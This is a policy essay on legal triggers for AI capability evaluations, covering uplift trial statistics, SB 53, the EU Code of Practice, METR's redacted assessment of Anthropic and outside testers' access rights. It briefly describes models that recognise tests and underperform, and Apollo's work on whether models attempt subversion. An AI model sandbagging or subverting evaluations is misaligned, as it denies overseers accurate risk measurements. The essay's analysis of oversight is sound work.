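Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Half the volunteers get the chatbot and half get only a search engine. Experts who don't know which group a volunteer was in decide whether each plan would work.

The tester has to state a claim narrow enough for the result to settle. A trial can show that novices who use the model with its refusals switched off produce a workable plan more often than novices with a search engine, but it cannot show that "this model is dangerous". Lam and colleagues ask for audit criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. Using the law's wording also helps. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with biological and other weapons, so a test showing only that a chatbot beats a textbook would leave room to dispute whether its help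 was expert-level.

A poorly chosen baseline can make a trigger useless. Suppose 20 per cent of volunteers succeed with a search engine, and each of four successive models raises the rate by five points. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will report a five-point uplift four times, although the fourth model has doubled the success rate. SB 53's exception for public information avoids this problem because it doesn't cover information that people can get only from another foundation model.

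Somebody has to write down the threshold and date it before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer can argue that the tester picked a threshold the model was bound to fail, and a critic can argue that the tester picked one it was bound to pass.

A developer that tests its own model has a strong reason to want a good score. Lam and colleagues count an evaluator as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply when the company pays. The safeguards they list include rules against selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. The contract should also settle who may publish the audit's results and methods, since most auditors of algorithms publish neither, often because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

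METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has suggested that companies could tell government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries about risks they can't make public. According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledged that a company that must disclose the risks it finds may stop looking for them, and that disclosure may give competitors useful information.

The last choice is which duty the evaluation triggers. It can be a report to a regulator, a larger trial, stronger safeguards or a delay in release. A duty that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse can be based on weaker evidence than a ban.

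### If-then commitments and the European code

AI companies already make if-then commitments, in which a company promises to put specified safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, rated those frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. They observed that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, and asked what the companies had promised.

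Companies can revise their own safety commitments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 limits this freedom slightly by requiring large developers that make a material change to their frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce what it calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

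A signatory has to define tiers of measurable capabilities for each systemic risk, with at least one tier above what its model has reached. It decides what level of risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests underestimated the model's capabilities. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

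The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignores its own tiers loses its easiest way of proving that it has complied. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test a model itself, demand safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. These strong powers apply to Meta too, but each company still sets its own tiers. To act against a developer that had set them too high, the Commission would have to show that the developer's judgement breached a general duty, which is much harder than showing that a score had passed a limit.

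### For and against automatic triggers

A numerical trigger lets legislators settle the threshold once, when no particular product is at stake. The duty then applies to any model that crosses the threshold, whether or not officials are interested at the time, so evaluators don't have to wait for a policy window. The federal housing case against Facebook had the same advantage. Companies also benefit because they know in advance what could delay a product.

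Critics object that companies will game any test with consequences. A developer can train its model to do badly on tasks it knows in advance, choose tasks on which models are weak, or recruit too few volunteers to detect an effect. A law can reduce the problem by having someone else choose the tasks, keeping some of them secret, and setting a minimum number of participants. The New York hiring audits suggest that companies could still do a lot with any discretion the law leaves them.

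Another objection is that a single metric may measure the wrong thing, as Virginia's 98 per cent rule for police face recognition does. Drafters can use several metrics and let the regulator act on other evidence when a model falls short of the threshold. This fixes the trigger, but the regulator's discretion brings back the lobbying that the automatic rule was supposed to avoid.

The hardest objection to answer is that if company staff or technical specialists choose the threshold, unelected people decide whether a product is legal. Defenders can point out that agencies already set numerical limits on pollutants and drug impurities, under powers a legislature gave them and after public comment. But those agencies often have decades of data on doses and harm, while anyone setting a limit on uplift today has only a handful of trials. Bommasani and colleagues advise officials to build in ways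 to update thresholds and to replace the measure if it stops serving its purpose. The case for automatic triggers is therefore good when crossing a threshold leads to reporting or retesting, but much weaker when it leads to a ban.

### What "statistically significant uplift" would catch

The choice of statistic can matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose the chatbot in the laboratory-planning trial really does raise the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, and a law applies whenever a trial finds "statistically significant uplift". The usual test, two-sided at the 5 per cent level, counts a result as significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the chatbot had no effect.

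With 40 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.102

where 0.3 is the average success rate. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 20 points. The real difference is exactly 20 points, so about half of all such trials will miss it. With 100 people per group, the required difference falls to about 13 points and the trial detects the uplift 88 per cent of the time. With 20 per group, it does so only a little over a quarter of the time.

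The developer can avoid the duty by running a smaller trial, even though the model is just as dangerous. The trigger also ignores the size of the effect, so a two-point rise could be statistically significant in a study with thousands of people in each group.

A law's trigger could instead be the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the largest uplift reasonably compatible with the data. The law might apply unless that limit is below 15 points. Suppose that 8 of 40 people succeed with the search engine and 14 of 40 with the chatbot. The difference is 15 points, and the interval runs from about −4 to 34. The law would apply because an uplift of 34 points hasn't been ruled out, even though the interval includes zero and so wouldn't meet a significance trigger.

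The table gives the approximate chance that each trigger applies.

| People per group | Model adds 20 points: significance trigger (%) | Model adds 20 points: upper-limit trigger (%) | Model adds nothing: significance trigger (%) | Model adds nothing: upper-limit trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 99 | 2.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 88 | Over 99 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 200 | 99 | Over 99 | 2.5 | 4 |

The upper-limit trigger almost never misses the dangerous model, but in a trial with 40 people per group it would flag a harmless model 60 per cent of the time (last column). Developers can lower that rate by recruiting more people, so this rule gives them a reason to run large trials, unlike the significance rule, which favours small ones.

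Large trials aren't always practical, especially in a laboratory. With the success rates assumed here, a trial the size of Active Site's, with 153 novices, would wrongly flag a harmless model more than a third of the time. Groups of 200 people are realistic for written tasks that take an afternoon.

A legislature could use both statistics. If the upper limit exceeded 15 points, the developer would have to notify the regulator, apply stronger safeguards and run a bigger trial. If the uplift was also statistically significant, the developer would have to wait for an outside review before release. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it adopted precautionary safeguards in May 2025.

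Whether 15 points is the right figure depends on how many people would attempt the task and how much damage one success would do. Statistics can't determine how much of that risk is tolerable, so someone accountable has to decide.

### Models that recognise tests, and results that expire

Both triggers depend on the model performing as well as it can. If it detects a test and underperforms, the trial will find little uplift, and recruiting more people will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Evaluators can test a version without refusals, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and compare its behaviour in tests and in everyday use. Signatories to the Code of Practice are already expected to give some outside evaluators that reasoning and the least restricted version.

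Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, is trying a broader approach at OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months there examining four claims, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim is particularly useful because it relies on how models behaved outside tests.

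Results also go out of date quickly, and Active Site's were already out of date when it published them. If a duty applied to a model only after a trial of that model, the developer would usually have released a newer one by the time the duty took effect. One solution is to give every result an expiry date and to extend any duty that a model triggers to the developer's later models that score at least as well on cheaper tests. The developer could then escape the duty only by running a new trial.

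### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators can't measure some risks without the developer's records. One is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind, and the company publishes reports on whether its models have come near it.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

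Anthropic published its next report in August. In the public version it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put the gain at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

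METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger study of its own, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

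Whether a legal trigger set at a factor of two applied here would depend on which figure the rule used. The central estimate is just below two and would not meet the threshold, but the upper limit of 2.8 would. Either way, the government would have to accept the figures largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

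Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying. METR could also state its main conclusions freely, tell readers that the company had redacted material and describe the important gaps. Anthropic might not have given METR access without the right to redact.

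Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the reasoning in METR's report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. A week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

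Outsiders who don't trust a company must trust its auditor, and then someone has to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues call this the "regress of mistrust", a phrase they borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. But according to METR, AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. That is a weaker tie than a fee, though METR would lose a lot if companies stopped cooperating.

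*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress more than its observations of current models. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company did not have to settle whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

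METR published five days before the filing, so it passes the timing test. But Anthropic had the same data and more, and might have reached that conclusion anyway. The case scores 2 on the outcome scale if Byrne's letter counts as an inquiry, and 1 if not.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how vulnerable those employees can be. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

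OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details, but added that its work required a high degree of trust.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the breach of Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.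 In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't disclose without revealing the same sensitive information, and a company that gives evaluators access still needs rules about what staff share with them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee whose duties included briefing an evaluator lost his job over how he did it. Either way, other employees who read about the case may tell the next evaluator less.

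SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations. It covers certain employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with power to act. It doesn't cover outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. A small amendment could add evaluators who work under an agreement with the developer. The drafters would also have to require evaluators to keep secrets, or an employee could pass on a document valuable to a competitor and call it a safety disclosure.

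OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

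These rules protect OpenAI from having an offhand comment reported as company policy, and may protect employees too. They also let the company keep out a true statement if no document supports it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that they fell short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. METR, for example, sets its own priorities, but its assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

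### Rights for outside testers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the team has six members, who get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators keeping resident examiners at the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

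The comparison with banking is incomplete because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic grants METR's access by agreement. A legislature could make such access compulsory for developers above a certain size, with redaction terms like those of October, and could give a regulator the right to see whatever the public version omits. Byrne's committee could then have checked METR's reasoning through the regulator without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress could subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

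The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a model for deciding which researchers get access to data. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, explain that researchers attached to a research organisation can apply to study a systemic risk on a very large platform or search engine. If they qualify, a national regulator or the Commission requests the data for them, and the platform has to provide it or offer an effective alternative. Britain's Online Safety Act has no equivalent, although it requires Ofcom to report on researchers' access to data.

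Compulsory access would create risks. Each additional person with access to unreleased models gives spies and thieves another possible way to reach them. A regulator that chooses the testers can choose friendly ones, or leave out critics after a change of government. Giving evaluations legal status also attracts firms that sell compliance. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional auditing firms could standardise ambitious research methods until they lose most of their substance, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Anthropic's evaluators already include the consultancy Accenture as well as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. A company may also cooperate less under compulsion and hand over only what the law specifies. METR got most of its best evidence from Anthropic without any law requiring it.

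Many testers only want to examine a public product without losing their account or being sued. The usual proposal for them is a safe harbour, a legal promise that testers acting in good faith won't be penalised for their work. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this to California in 2025. The Code of Practice contains a version for independent evaluators who are given access by signatories after release. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

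Opponents worry that people planning an attack would claim to be testers. GAO's investigators got their plans partly by giving false reasons for their requests, and a company's monitors can't easily distinguish a tester who does this from a real attacker. Registration would help, because a tester could tell a regulator beforehand which products and harms a study covers, and the company could check with the regulator before suspending an account or calling the police. The company wouldn't learn about the study in advance, so it couldn't prepare the model for it. Small groups and journalists may find registration burdensome, and some won't want a government to know what they are investigating. A safe harbour that also protected unregistered testers from civil lawsuits, while leaving companies free to close those testers' accounts, would partly address these concerns.
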